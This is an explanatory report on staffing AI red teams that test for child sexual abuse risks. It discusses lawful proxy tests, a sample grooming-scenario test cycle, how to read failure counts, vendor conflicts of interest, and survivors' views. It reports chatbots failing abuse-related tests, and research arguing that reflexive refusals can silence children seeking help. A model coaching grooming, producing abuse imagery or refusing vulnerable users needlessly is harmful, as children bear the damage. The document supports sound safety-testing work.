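# Recruiting Abuse Specialists, Survivors and Former Offenders for AI Red Teams

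## What red teaming for abuse risks involves

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find how an AI system can fail or be misused. The US military coined the term for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy, and red stood for the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Computer security teams later borrowed the term for staged break-ins. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and describes the version AI developers now use, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful or wrong responses before its users do, and record how the safeguards failed.

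Developers use red teaming to test for many harms, from hate speech to terrorism. Choosing testers is unusually hard for sexual abuse, especially the sexual exploitation of children, because few people know how offenders behave, and the worst material is illegal to make and can hurt people who view it. A developer therefore has to decide whether to recruit investigators, content moderators, survivors or former offenders, or to involve as few people as possible.

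Testing can be manual or automated. In manual testing, a person tries something, reads the response and decides what to try next. In automated testing, a program sends the system many requests, often written by another AI model, and software grades the responses. According to the Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from the technology industry's joint body against online child sexual exploitation, people are better at finding new routes of attack and subtle failures. But they test few cases, and their results are generally not a statistical sample. Programs test far more cases and produce better statistics, though they may miss a strategy nobody has thought of yet.

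Manual testers don't have to be experts. Gillespie and colleagues mention an early project in which the AI developer Anthropic told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", and a 2023 hacking conference where more than 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, attacked leading language models.

### The kinds of abuse at issue

The gravest risk is that a system generates child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, video or other records of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones where the law covers them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK hotline that finds such material online and works to remove it. *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026) reports that in 2025 the hotline's analysts identified 8,029 images and videos, all made with AI, that realistically depicted the sexual abuse of children. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.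 AI material is still a small share of what the hotline handles, but the count is probably too low because analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates that it is.

A chatbot could also help with grooming, which means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them. It might advise the adult or write the messages. Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, lists mass-produced grooming conversations on its page *Red teaming for AI companies* as one of the misuses that make testing necessary.

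Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) defines sexual extortion as a threat to distribute private, sensitive material showing a child unless the child meets a demand for money, sexual favours or more images. Adults are also victims of this crime. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a study in which 13% of US victims of sexual extortion reported that the perpetrator had used AI to create the blackmail material. They also cite an Australian survey of young people in which 41% of victims reported digital manipulation of some kind.

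The last risk is intimate images made without consent. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff explain in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that a deepfake is a real photograph or video altered with AI, and that "nudifying" is deepfaking that removes a person's clothes. The victims may be adults or children. Kale and colleagues write that 1 in 17 American teenagers report that someone has made deepfake nudes of them. These risks overlap, because a nudified picture of a child can be CSAM and an extortionist can use it as a threat.

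Red teaming at a large developer addresses only part of this problem. Kale and colleagues note that most AI-generated abuse material now comes from open-source models, which people can download and alter on their own computers. Testing before release can still influence what such a model can do, but the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

### Lawful proxies

Intentionally generating CSAM is a crime in most countries. Most testing therefore uses lawful proxies, which are legal test scenarios that take the place of ones that would produce illegal material. (The UK is making an exception: the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for ministers to permit selected organisations to test more directly.)

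For image models, Thorn suggests testing separately whether the model can produce sexual content showing adults and whether it can produce realistic pictures of children. Neither test requires an illegal image. Thorn reasons that if a model performs well on both and is good at compositional generalisation, which means combining attributes it learned from separate examples, it may well be able to produce CSAM.

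Some experimental evidence supports this reasoning. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blond people and, separately, on pictures of people wearing glasses. The models then produced blond people in glasses, although the training data contained no such picture. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described a related result in an interview for Mithani's *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). Her team filtered out about 94% of the training images for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

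These results make the proxy more useful as a warning than as reassurance. A model with both abilities deserves suspicion, but so may a model whose developer has removed most of the relevant training images. Neither check shows how a finished product, with its filters switched on, would respond to someone determined to misuse it. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls the methods that most companies rely on "indirect and imperfect".

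Kale and colleagues report that some developers avoid such testing entirely. Others disclose little about it. Runway, a video-generation company, promises in *Our Approach to Child Safety* to test thoroughly before release "to the extent legally permissible", but outsiders cannot tell from that phrase how far the testing goes.

Text is sometimes easier to test. Testers may be able to check directly, without a proxy, whether a chatbot gives grooming advice, though the law on written material differs between countries. The Technology Coalition has experts, including lawyers, decide which risks a team can test directly and which need a proxy.

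### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose chatbot that can also edit photographs. The steps in this example follow the cycle that Thorn and the Technology Coalition recommend.

The team first lists what the product can do and asks how someone could use each ability against a child. It then chooses one risk, that the chatbot would coach an adult in grooming. Knowledge of abuse can change the list. An engineer might rate photo editing as harmless, but someone who has worked on extortion cases would probably move it near the top because, as the IWF reports, perpetrators no longer need to obtain an intimate picture from a child before threatening them.

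Next, someone writes a scenario that sets out who the imagined user is, what that person wants, in which language and over how many messages, and which responses will count as failures. The failure criteria are best set before the test, so that nobody can change them afterwards. Writing the scenario is probably the step where knowledge of abuse matters most. Kale and colleagues warn that red-team prompts may not reflect what offenders actually do. Grooming is usually gradual, and much of it can pass for ordinary friendliness. A tester who does not know this may invent a user who states his purpose in the first message, and the team learns very little when the chatbot refuses him.

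The tester, or a program, then probes the system by playing out the scenario, varying it and recording every exchange. The form of the probe affects the result. In a September 2026 report on its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic found that, in tests covering many kinds of harm, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. A tester who knows the subject has an advantage in long exchanges because they can recognise a half-useful answer and follow it up, where someone else would log a pass and move on.

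A grader now compares each response with the written criteria. A simple pass or fail is too crude, and the Technology Coalition asks for criteria that separate kinds and levels of harm. A grader without the right background may pass advice that looks harmless but could help an offender, or fail a response that explains the warning signs of grooming to a worried parent. A developer who acts on the second mistake will make the chatbot less useful to people who protect children. Partly for this reason, developers also test harmless requests. The table of contents of one Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, lists tests of benign requests next to tests of harmful ones, with a separate section on child safety.

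The team records internally what it tested, how, and what went wrong. The company may also have a legal duty to report some results externally. Even a careful proxy test can accidentally produce illegal content. Under the Technology Coalition's guidance, companies must report such content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for these reports, or to the relevant authority elsewhere. The Coalition has written a standard template for telling NCMEC that the content came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so that police do not lose time on it. Abuse expertise helps a team recognise what it has to report and describe it in terms that investigators use.

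Engineers can fix a problem by retraining the model, adding a filter, restricting a feature, or changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. After tests of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models showed room for improvement in some areas of child safety, Anthropic updated the system prompt of its claude.ai service and reported that this largely dealt with the problems. Changing a system prompt takes little time or money, but another company that builds on the same model normally writes its own and may not get the same protection. An adviser who understands abuse can point out when a fix misses the harm, such as when a nudity filter fails to catch a grooming conversation in which nobody mentions sex.

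Last, the team runs the test again. Thorn's standard is that the new version should be less able to produce the bad output when given the same query. This test is necessary but rather weak, since a developer can pass it by blocking one phrasing. A better retest includes new variants, and someone with knowledge of offenders can suggest what a determined person would try next. Thorn wants red teaming repeated throughout development, and the Technology Coalition adds that safeguards can degrade as models and products change, so misuse that a company detects after launch should inform later rounds.

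### Four jobs and the people who might do them

The red teaming in the walk-through involves at least four jobs, which differ in what they expose a person to and what they reveal about the system. Arguments about recruitment tend to treat these as a single job.

| Job | Must the person see harmful outputs? | Does the person learn where the system is weak? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing scenarios | No | Only if someone shares the results |
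| Probing the system | Yes, as they appear | Yes, at first hand |
| Grading outputs | Yes, often in volume | Partly |
| Advising on fixes | Usually not; a summary may do | Yes, often in detail |

Companies can assign these four jobs to the same people or to different people. Gillespie and colleagues note that in Anthropic's early crowdworker project, the same people probed the model and judged its responses. If the jobs are separate, a person could describe patterns of offending in an interview without using the system, or help write the grading criteria without reading any outputs. Someone who objects to a group's involvement may object to only one or two of the jobs. The distress that testers can suffer comes mostly from probing and grading, although imagining an offender's plans can also distress scenario writers.

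Several groups could supply the knowledge. Investigators, such as police officers and hotline analysts, know how offenders operate across many cases. Trust and safety professionals write and enforce online services' rules against abuse, so they know how people misuse products. Survivors of abuse know what an offender's approach looked and felt like to its target, and which responses do further damage. Former offenders, who have committed the kind of offence in question and stopped, know from experience how offenders plan, but they raise the hardest questions about trust. Alternatively, a red team could recruit hardly anyone new and give its existing testers and automated tools what others have already written down.

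One person may belong to several of these groups. An investigator, moderator or former offender may also be a survivor. An employer will often not know this, and has no obvious right to ask.

### Reading failure counts

If specialists are worth recruiting, their findings should show it. But the number of failures they find can mislead without the number of attempts, as the Technology Coalition's guide shows. A total of 500 harmful outputs is a failure rate of 50% if they came from 1,000 attempts, but only 0.005% if they came from 10 million.

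Dividing the number of failures by the number of attempts does not make results comparable either, because attempts differ. A skilled tester who looks for weak points should produce a high failure rate, while a program that repeats mild requests will produce a low one on the same system. One company may count each message as an attempt, while another may count a whole conversation. Failures also vary in severity. The Coalition therefore advises readers to ask what a company tested, how and why it did so, and what it changed afterwards, and to compare two counts only when the testing behind them is comparable. It also distinguishes outputs that testers provoked from those that reached users.

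The Coalition represents companies that would have to publish such figures, so its members benefit if the public excuses high ones, but the arithmetic is still correct. By the same reasoning, a low count from a company that doesn't describe its methods may only mean that it tested badly. Even a low rate may not be good enough. Kale and colleagues argue that child safety demands strict guarantees, since a single piece of AI-generated CSAM is illegal in most countries and can harm a particular child.

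A failure count alone doesn't show whether new recruits have improved the testing. Suppose a developer hires two former investigators and its failure count doubles in the next round, which tests a new model. The model may be worse, the new testers may be better, or the team may have run more tests. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would have to give the old and new testers the same model and the same amount of time, and have someone grade the results without knowing who produced them.

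## The case for investigators and trust and safety professionals

The AI industry usually recruits people who know abuse through their work, such as investigators, trust and safety staff and child-protection workers. The Technology Coalition considers expert involvement one feature of effective red teaming. It names child safety specialists, trust and safety practitioners and lawyers, without ranking them.

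A general-purpose chatbot can fail in far more ways than a team can test, so the team has to guess which failures an offender would look for. Someone who has spent ten years on exploitation cases should guess better than a database engineer with as much experience, and should also be better at judging the chatbot's answers. These recruits have also handled the subject before, legally and under supervision, although some will bring trauma from that work.

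Supporters don't insist that specialists write every prompt, and the Coalition thinks automated tests have a role too. It gives reasons for this position but no experimental evidence.

### What the programmes disclose

Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, sells red teaming to AI companies. Its brochure *Protect your AI model from misuse* advertises stress testing focused on child sexual abuse and "offender typologies", which sort offenders by what they want and how they go about it. An adult who wants sexual images of children, a gang that extorts teenagers for money and a schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate would use an AI product in different ways. A red team that considers only the first will leave much of the product untested.

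One client quoted in the brochure says that three months of red teaming with Thorn's consultants identified limitations in its model and gaps in its policies. The brochure doesn't include a typology, the number of tests or a failure rate. Thorn has a good reason to keep the typologies private, since a detailed one could instruct offenders, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of tests or the failure rate.

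Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) is more informative, reporting that the company's own child safety experts lead its red teaming for sexual abuse and exploitation material. Anthropic trains participating employees to test responsibly and to report and preserve illegal content. It also pays outside specialists to test the model against its policies, partly to keep up with new trends in abuse. The company had already listed expert testing of particular domains among its methods, with depth as the main benefit, according to Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024).

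Anthropic reports that experts at Thorn told it about signals that often appear in grooming. The company used these signals to update its classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful messages, and to strengthen its usage policy. It also fine-tuned its models with the experts' feedback and added the signals to later tests. Thorn's experts could have supplied this knowledge without sending the model any messages. This is an unusually clear public account of how specialists' knowledge reaches a product, but Anthropic doesn't say how many experts it employs, what they did before, or how much the model improved.

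In 2023, OpenAI recruited more than 50 external experts for GPT-4, in fields that included cybersecurity, biological risk and trust and safety. It has since argued that independent testers make a risk assessment more credible because they reduce real or apparent conflicts of interest. OpenAI works with the nonprofit Thorn on child safety. Chelsea Carlson, who manages OpenAI's technical programme on child safety, praises Thorn's combination of expertise in *The Importance of Child Safety Red Teaming for Your AI Company*, a Thorn page that advertises the service. Her endorsement confirms that Thorn helps OpenAI assess its models, but it doesn't describe the testing.

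Industry-wide reporting doesn't fill the gap. In *Safety by Design*, Portnoff and Simpson (2025) gathered progress reports for Thorn from 11 companies that had signed its child safety principles, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One principle commits the signatories to repeated stress-testing during development. Companies could answer a survey or point to something they had already published, and Thorn audited neither. It analysed what a company still had to do only if the company agreed. On the commitment to keep abuse material out of training data, Thorn found nothing left to do at Civitai, Invoke or Metaphysic, but Civitai and Invoke build no models of their own and so had no training data to clean.

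Axios reported on an internal Meta document from June 2025 that emerged in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In Meta's own red teaming, its chatbots failed 66.8% of the tests for child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of those for suicide and self-harm. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified as an expert witness, said he would not want anyone under 18 exposed to some of these conversations. The testers were trying to provoke failures, so the figures don't show how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

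### Outsourced testing

Companies also buy testing by the hour. In the system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic (2026) says that it runs most evaluations in-house but also engages crowd workers through data-work platforms for tasks that include adversarial testing. Outsourcing helps companies test for abuse in more languages. A retired British detective, for example, may know a great deal about grooming but not speak enough Tagalog to test a chatbot in it.

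The outsourcing company TaskUs promotes its trust and safety experts in *Stress-Testing AI for Safety*. It says that, for three leading AI developers, they simulated abuse tactics across dialects and regions and trained reviewers to spot subtle risks. It advertises a 71% cut in responses involving CSAM.

That figure is close to useless without the starting failure rate. A 71% cut could take the rate from 10% to 2.9%, or from 0.1% to 0.029%. TaskUs doesn't define a failure either, or say whether it measured the improvement on new tests or on the ones that had exposed the failures. It also advertises shorter handling times, an odd selling point for adversarial testing, where a good tester may need to spend a long time on one promising conversation.

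The most controversial outsourced project came to light in June 2026. According to a WIRED investigation summarised in The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026), hundreds of people working for Covalen, a Meta contractor, created fake accounts for users under 18. They sent prompts and images to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, and logged the replies in spreadsheets. One round, which finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED reviewed a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, many of them written as if by a child in crisis. Hundreds concerned suicide and self-harm, hundreds more eating disorders, and at least 239 (about 6%) sex or romance.

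Meta called this responsible, standard industry practice and said it does not train its own models on such comparisons. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, disagreed. She told WIRED that a long project using accounts disguised as children is not what people usually mean by standard evaluation, and that safety can become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". All three rivals' terms of service prohibit this kind of testing.

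The project is weak evidence against specialist testing, because The Next Web mentions no child-protection background among the contractors. If anything, it shows what can go wrong when testers lack that background. Former contractors found the work alarming, and one said colleagues feared they might be creating or keeping abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought they did not qualify as abuse material, but testers should have clear instructions on what they may create or keep before they start.

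The project also tested a different risk from the one that offender typologies address. Its testers played children to learn how chatbots treat children, whereas typologies help testers play adult offenders and check whether a chatbot would help someone abuse a child. Both risks matter, and testing them takes different experts. Meta never told its rivals about the project, so the people who could have fixed the failures in their chatbots didn't hear about them from the testers. This makes the project hard to defend as child safety work, whatever Meta learned about its own products.

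### What each profession sees

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing these professions as red teamers, so any comparison has to start from what each of them encounters in an ordinary working week.

| Background | What reaches them | What mostly doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators | Individual cases in depth, including messages, devices and interviews | Offenders whom nobody has reported or detected |
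| Moderators and other trust and safety staff | Many attempts to misuse one service, most of which never become police cases | What the same people do elsewhere, or on their own computers |
| Clinicians and child-protection workers | The effects of abuse, and how children come to tell someone | How offenders use the technology |

Investigators have the advantage of seeing cases from start to finish. Someone who has read months of messages between an offender and a child can write the dull, friendly middle of a grooming conversation, which an outsider would probably leave out. But the offenders in these cases are the ones who got caught. If careful offenders escape more often, investigators will know less about how they operate than about how careless ones do.

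How much this matters depends on the product. A mainstream chatbot whose operator can monitor accounts and report users is a poor choice for a careful offender, so testing it against careless ones is a sensible place to begin. A model that people can download and run privately will attract more skilled users, so the gap in investigators' knowledge is more serious there. Moderators can fill some of that gap because they see attempts that never lead to an arrest. But most of what they see has been flagged by software or reported by users, so they also know most about the abuse that existing defences catch. Red teaming is supposed to find the abuse those defences miss, and hiring more people from either profession won't fully solve that problem.

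Their knowledge also goes out of date, and their knowledge of tools does so fastest. A detective who retired in 2021 will never have worked on a case involving AI-generated video, which the IWF's analysts still rarely saw in 2024. The ways adults win children's trust change more slowly, so the same detective may still be a good judge of a grooming conversation. Anthropic tries to stay current by having staff monitor public forums for new patterns of abuse and by commissioning outside tests. A developer could also employ people who still do the work part-time, although serving police officers may not be free to share what they learn from open cases.

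Another worry is that investigators will bring police habits into product work. An investigator builds a case against one suspect, often with good reason to think that person did something, while a chatbot's developer has to write rules for millions of people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. A former detective who grades requests with a suspect in mind may mark too many innocent ones as dangerous. The team can check for this with little effort by mixing harmless requests into the material the detective grades and counting how many the detective marks as dangerous.

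Trust and safety staff work with written policies, which can be reduced to checklists. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One tested a social media company's chatbot by checking whether it used banned words from an assigned list. Another, a specialist in risk and crisis management, worked from a government-backed list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Such a list would be nearly useless against grooming, where the individual words are usually innocent. Good trust and safety professionals know this, but their employers may still ask for a checklist because it is quick to complete and easy to show to a regulator.

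Clinicians and child-protection workers know things that the other groups mostly learn second-hand. Children often tell someone about abuse late and in fragments, and may take back what they said if the first response frightens them. Some children will now give those first hints to a chatbot. A clinician can judge whether the chatbot's reply would lead a child to say more or go quiet. A team focused on offenders may never test for replies that silence a child. But few clinicians have experience attacking software, and they may not know what a product can do.

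Ren and colleagues found an example of this problem at a company that invited psychologists to guide the training of the AI therapy product it was building. According to an engineer there, the psychologists' assessment questionnaires were sound, but users felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI presented them. The team eventually shortened the questionnaires because people were impatient with long ones. This is one engineer's account of a product unrelated to child abuse, and the psychologists might describe it differently. But the difficulty is plausible, because advice that works in a clinic can fail in a chatbot. A specialist therefore needs a colleague who understands the product.

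A sensible team would probably divide the work. An investigator could write the offender's side of a scenario, a trust and safety professional could adapt it to the product's features, and a clinician could grade the responses a child would receive. Few companies will need all of these people full-time, which helps explain why so much of this expertise comes from consultants.

### Specialists who sell what they recommend

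The organisations that tell AI companies they need specialist testing often sell it to them too. Thorn's position is the most complicated. Its *Safety by Design* (2025) recounts that the nonprofit and its partner All Tech Is Human secured child safety commitments from leading AI companies in April 2024. Thorn now collects and publishes the companies' progress reports. Its brochure includes a checklist that tells developers to "conduct thorough red teaming sessions", and also offers Thorn's own red teaming, policy advice and detection software.

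Each of these roles makes sense by itself, since few organisations understand both child abuse and machine learning, and a nonprofit has to pay its staff. But together they give Thorn little reason to announce that a client didn't need its help, or that a signatory which is also a customer has done badly. To its credit, Thorn says plainly that it has not verified the companies' reports, but this also means that nobody has checked them.

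The clients also have interests at stake. When OpenAI praises Thorn, it is also telling the public that it chose a good partner. TaskUs wants more contracts, and the Technology Coalition represents the companies whose products are being tested. A consultant who hopes for repeat business may soften a report, so hiring outsiders removes only part of the conflict of interest that OpenAI wanted to avoid. In-house experts have a similar conflict, because the company whose product they criticise pays their salary.

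None of this shows that the advice is wrong. Doctors also earn money from treatments they recommend, but patients can rely on trials that somebody else has checked. AI developers have no such trials from these vendors. Until they do, they should treat testimonials and headline percentages as advertising. They could ask a vendor for the number of attempts, the grading criteria and the results on fresh tests, which the vendor could provide without revealing how offenders operate.

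### What happens to specialist findings

The testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had seen product teams ignore good advice in several ways, and timing was a common cause. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and perhaps a delayed launch, so the people who report it become a nuisance.

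The pressure was sometimes open. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to save trouble later. Another team found a deep flaw in an AI weather system, and the team's furious leaders ordered it to stop the attacks. An engineer at an e-commerce platform explained that the company was happy to be the second worst in its industry on safety, because regulators would go after the worst.

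Low status also made red teams easier to ignore. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another case the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. A former police investigator or an experienced head of trust and safety would be harder to ignore, though supporters of recruiting specialists seldom make this argument. But seniority doesn't give a tester control over the launch date, and an outside consultant may have left before anyone decides what to fix.

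The risk specialist in the study recalled a manager who told the red team to use its imagination and avoid documented strategies, on the assumption that engineers would already have fixed those. This is poor advice when testing for child abuse risks, because much of what investigators know concerns old, ordinary methods that still work, and a team looking for new ones may skip them.

A second study suggests that many people who build public tests do so without specialists. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming language models. All had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, and one was still in high school. None had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming, although some had on other projects. One participant said that machines can't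 reliably judge some categories of harm, and that professionals should check, for instance, whether a model's dangerous instructions are accurate.

The absence of specialists affects what these datasets can detect. Nineteen of the 22 participants studied single messages, which would miss grooming that develops over a long conversation. Ten had reused existing datasets, usually adopting their definitions of harm as well. If the original creators understood child exploitation poorly, their mistakes can pass into later tests whose makers never discuss the subject. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also describe one participant who concentrated on illegal suggestions because they seemed the most important and easiest to test. That is a reasonable way for a student to choose a project, but a child-protection worker would probably have chosen differently.

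Both studies are limited as evidence about abuse specialists, because neither sample appears to include one. Ren and colleagues' participants were mostly young men in China, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited through public datasets and persuaded only three people from industry to take part, so their results provide little evidence about a dedicated child safety team at a large AI company. Anthropic's use of Thorn's grooming signals shows that a developer can act on expert advice when it wants to, though companies naturally publicise the advice they followed.

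Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early and continuing it throughout development, when changes are cheaper and the testers seem less like saboteurs. For abuse specialists, this would mean a say in whether a product should, for example, let strangers message teenagers or edit photographs of real people. However, one participant observed that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for the weaknesses that the developers already expect. Outside specialists have a better chance of noticing a problem that everyone inside has stopped seeing, although in-house specialists have a better chance of getting it fixed. A developer that can afford both should use both, and should require the product team to answer each serious finding in writing before launch.

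## The case for abuse survivors

Much abuse never comes to the attention of investigators, moderators or clinicians. Anglia Ruskin University's *UK child sexual abuse survivors lack support* describes research in which 21% of survivors had never disclosed the abuse, and two in five UK survivors had taken more than 21 years to disclose it. Professionals who learn only from people who came forward may know little about what kept the others from doing so.

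Two separate arguments support including survivors in red teams. One is that they know things about abuse that other testers don't, which a developer could check by comparing the failures each group finds. The other is that people who live with a risk deserve, as a matter of fairness, a say in how companies test for it, even if they find no failures that other testers miss.

### What survivors know

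Coercion can look different to the person being coerced. An investigator reads a grooming conversation knowing how it ended, while the child who received the messages saw a friend who was kind at first and later hurt or angry. Suppose a 13-year-old asks a chatbot to help her apologise to an older friend she met online, who is upset that she didn't reply last night. An engineer may treat this as a writing task and give a graceful apology full marks. A survivor may recognise a child who already feels responsible for an adult's moods, and want the chatbot to ask about the friend first. A good clinician would probably notice this too, so the survivor's advantage here may be small.

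Survivors may have more to contribute when the question is which responses stop a child from telling anyone. Many safety tests count a refusal as a success. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, argue that a refusal can be one more barrier for a young person who already hesitates to ask for help, and can delay the next attempt. They showed simulated exchanges to 19 practitioners, many of them social workers, therapists or psychologists, who work with vulnerable young people, and asked whether each reply would leave the child better or worse off. The practitioners identified replies that looked appropriate but could do harm.

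Cha and colleagues asked practitioners rather than young people because studies of children often need a parent's consent, which tends to exclude the children at highest risk. Children may also hold back when nobody can promise them confidentiality, and parents may want different things from a chatbot than their children do. Adult survivors would avoid most of these difficulties, since they can consent for themselves and many remember exactly which reply made them stop talking. But a 45-year-old survivor remembers trying to tell a teacher or an aunt, and a child may react differently to a chatbot.

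Survivors of recorded abuse also know how images can control a person long after the abuse has stopped, even if nobody makes a threat. Ballin, Humphries and colleagues (2025), in *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, quote a victim impact statement by a woman who uses the name Amy. Therapy had once made her think she was getting over the abuse, but she describes living in constant fear that someone will see the pictures and recognise her. Ballin and colleagues add that when someone uses AI to add "new" pictures to an existing series, the legal distinction between real and synthetic images may mean nothing to the victim.

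This knowledge could broaden a test plan beyond checking whether a model produces abusive images. A survivor might also ask what the chatbot tells a frightened 15-year-old whose classmate has made a fake nude of her, and whether advice to tell her parents accounts for the chance that they won't believe the picture is fake.

### How survivors' judgements compare with experts'

The closest thing to a test of this argument is *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026). It collected answers from four chatbots to questions asked by adults whose partners used technology to monitor, harass or control them. Two of the chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were general-purpose models that are now old. The other two, Ruth and Aimee, were built for people abused by a partner. Expert researchers graded the answers for accuracy,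 completeness and safety. Separately, 114 survivors each read five answers and rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow.

The survivors' comments identified practical obstacles. One chatbot advised a person whose ex owned the family phone plan to get a separate plan. A survivor pointed out that this would be hard with a spouse who pays the bills, and that even raising it could start an argument about why. Fear of retaliation came up 72 times. The experts had already marked answers down for omitting a warning about retaliation, but the survivors showed how it would arise at home. They also complained 71 times that answers were overwhelming, including one that ran to 692 words. These complaints are a useful correction because experts who grade for completeness could easily push a chatbot towards longer answers.

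However, the survivors gave their best average ratings to Aimee, and the experts judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the worst result of the four chatbots. The survivors weren't asked to rate safety, but a developer that relied on their ratings alone would have preferred the chatbot that most often left out a safety warning or gave dangerous advice. The survivors also didn't give significantly better ratings to answers that the experts considered perfect, although there were only 22 of those. Survivors and experts seem to have been measuring different things, which is a good reason to ask both groups rather than replace one with the other.

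### A claim to a say

Some decisions in red teaming have no technical answer, such as which harms to test first, how severe a failure must be to delay a launch, and how many innocent requests to block to stop one dangerous one. Survivors know the harm these failures cause. Those whose images still circulate have a further stake because, as Ballin and colleagues note, AI-generated abuse material may incorporate existing abuse imagery or the likenesses of real children. A test that accidentally produces illegal material could therefore depict a real person.

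Institutions have seldom asked for abuse survivors' views. Ballin and colleagues reviewed the literature on how police, courts, companies and researchers use CSAM in their work, and found almost no survivors' opinions before a 2017 Canadian survey of 150 survivors. They quote a lawyer for abused children who says several clients would have welcomed police use of their images to catch abusers. The lawyer thought being consulted would have given these clients a sense of control, which the abuse had taken away.

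The same Australian group then put the question to survivors. Monash University's *Handle with care* describes the 2025 study, which the group ran with Bravehearts, a child-protection nonprofit. The researchers interviewed 13 survivors and 11 professionals in law enforcement, justice or policy, received 87 anonymous survey responses, and consulted survivors at every stage. Many participants distrusted current practice, and some felt that even lawful use of the material could continue the original harm. The 24 recommendations include an opt-in notification scheme for survivors, better ways of giving consent, and a duty of care for institutions that use the material.

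An earlier article on the research, *'Held at ransom'*, gives figures from a survey of 80 survivors:

| Question | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Want to know how the material will be used | 90% |
| Want to decide how it will be used, if at all | 90% |
| Would want all of it destroyed, given the choice | 75% |
| Would agree to its use in technology that finds and removes copies | 80% |
| Comfortable with its retention to investigate or prosecute their own abuser | 70% |
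| Comfortable with its use to investigate or prosecute crimes against other children | 70% |

Many of the people who wanted the material destroyed must also have accepted its use for detection, since the two shares add up to far more than 100%. The article presents that acceptance as a second choice, because complete destruction may be impossible. Purpose matters a great deal to these survivors, but they still want to be asked, even when the purpose is good. Few had been in a position to object. Only 45% of respondents whose abuse had been recorded knew that technology companies used such material in their work.

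The participants in Monash University's *The survivors' perspective* were volunteers, and only Australian residents over 18 were invited. They also answered a question about real records of abuse, whereas most red teams use lawful proxies and don't need anyone's images. The importance of purpose probably carries over to red teaming. A survivor may gladly help to stop a chatbot from coaching offenders, but object if the company later uses the recorded sessions to train an unrelated product.

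Having a claim to a say also doesn't entitle survivors to decide everything. Safety rules burden other people too, such as a parent whose innocent family photographs get blocked by a filter, or a teenager who can't get an answer about sex. And survivors can influence priorities without testing the system themselves, so this argument supports including them when the company plans its tests but doesn't show that they should carry them out.

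### What companies and charities have tried

No public account appears to exist of an AI developer or evaluator recruiting survivors, as survivors, to red-team a model for abuse risks. OpenAI says its in-house child safety experts help refine its safeguards. The Technology Coalition's guide ends its list of useful experts with "others with knowledge" of the harms, which would cover survivors, but the guide doesn't name them.

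A few projects outside the companies come close. *Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026) describes plans by Our Wave, a US organisation for survivors of sexual harm, to evaluate ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by having survivors review their answers directly. The tests would cover crises, consistency between survivors of different backgrounds, and replies to people who haven't yet put a name to what happened to them. The last category is a good idea that a team working from a list of crimes might never think of. But the project is at an early design stage and has no results.

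Chayn, which supports survivors of gender-based violence, has involved practitioners and researchers in design. According to *Resisting Humanization* (2026), it held roundtables and interviews in 2024 and 2025 about how language models might help survivors, and the participants wrote a framework for responsible development. In 2025 Chayn released Survivor AI, which helps people ask online platforms to take down intimate images shared without consent. Researchers have also interviewed victims about AI-generated abuse material, for a report published by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. The 52 interviewees also included teachers, platform staff, police and legislators. None of these projects shows how well survivors would do at red teaming, and a developer that wanted to find out would have to run the first trial.

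### Roles and exposure

Survivors could do anything from advising on a test plan to attacking the system, and the exposure differs greatly.

| Role | What the survivor does | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting priorities | Says which harms and which users the team has overlooked | No model outputs, though the discussion may bring back memories |
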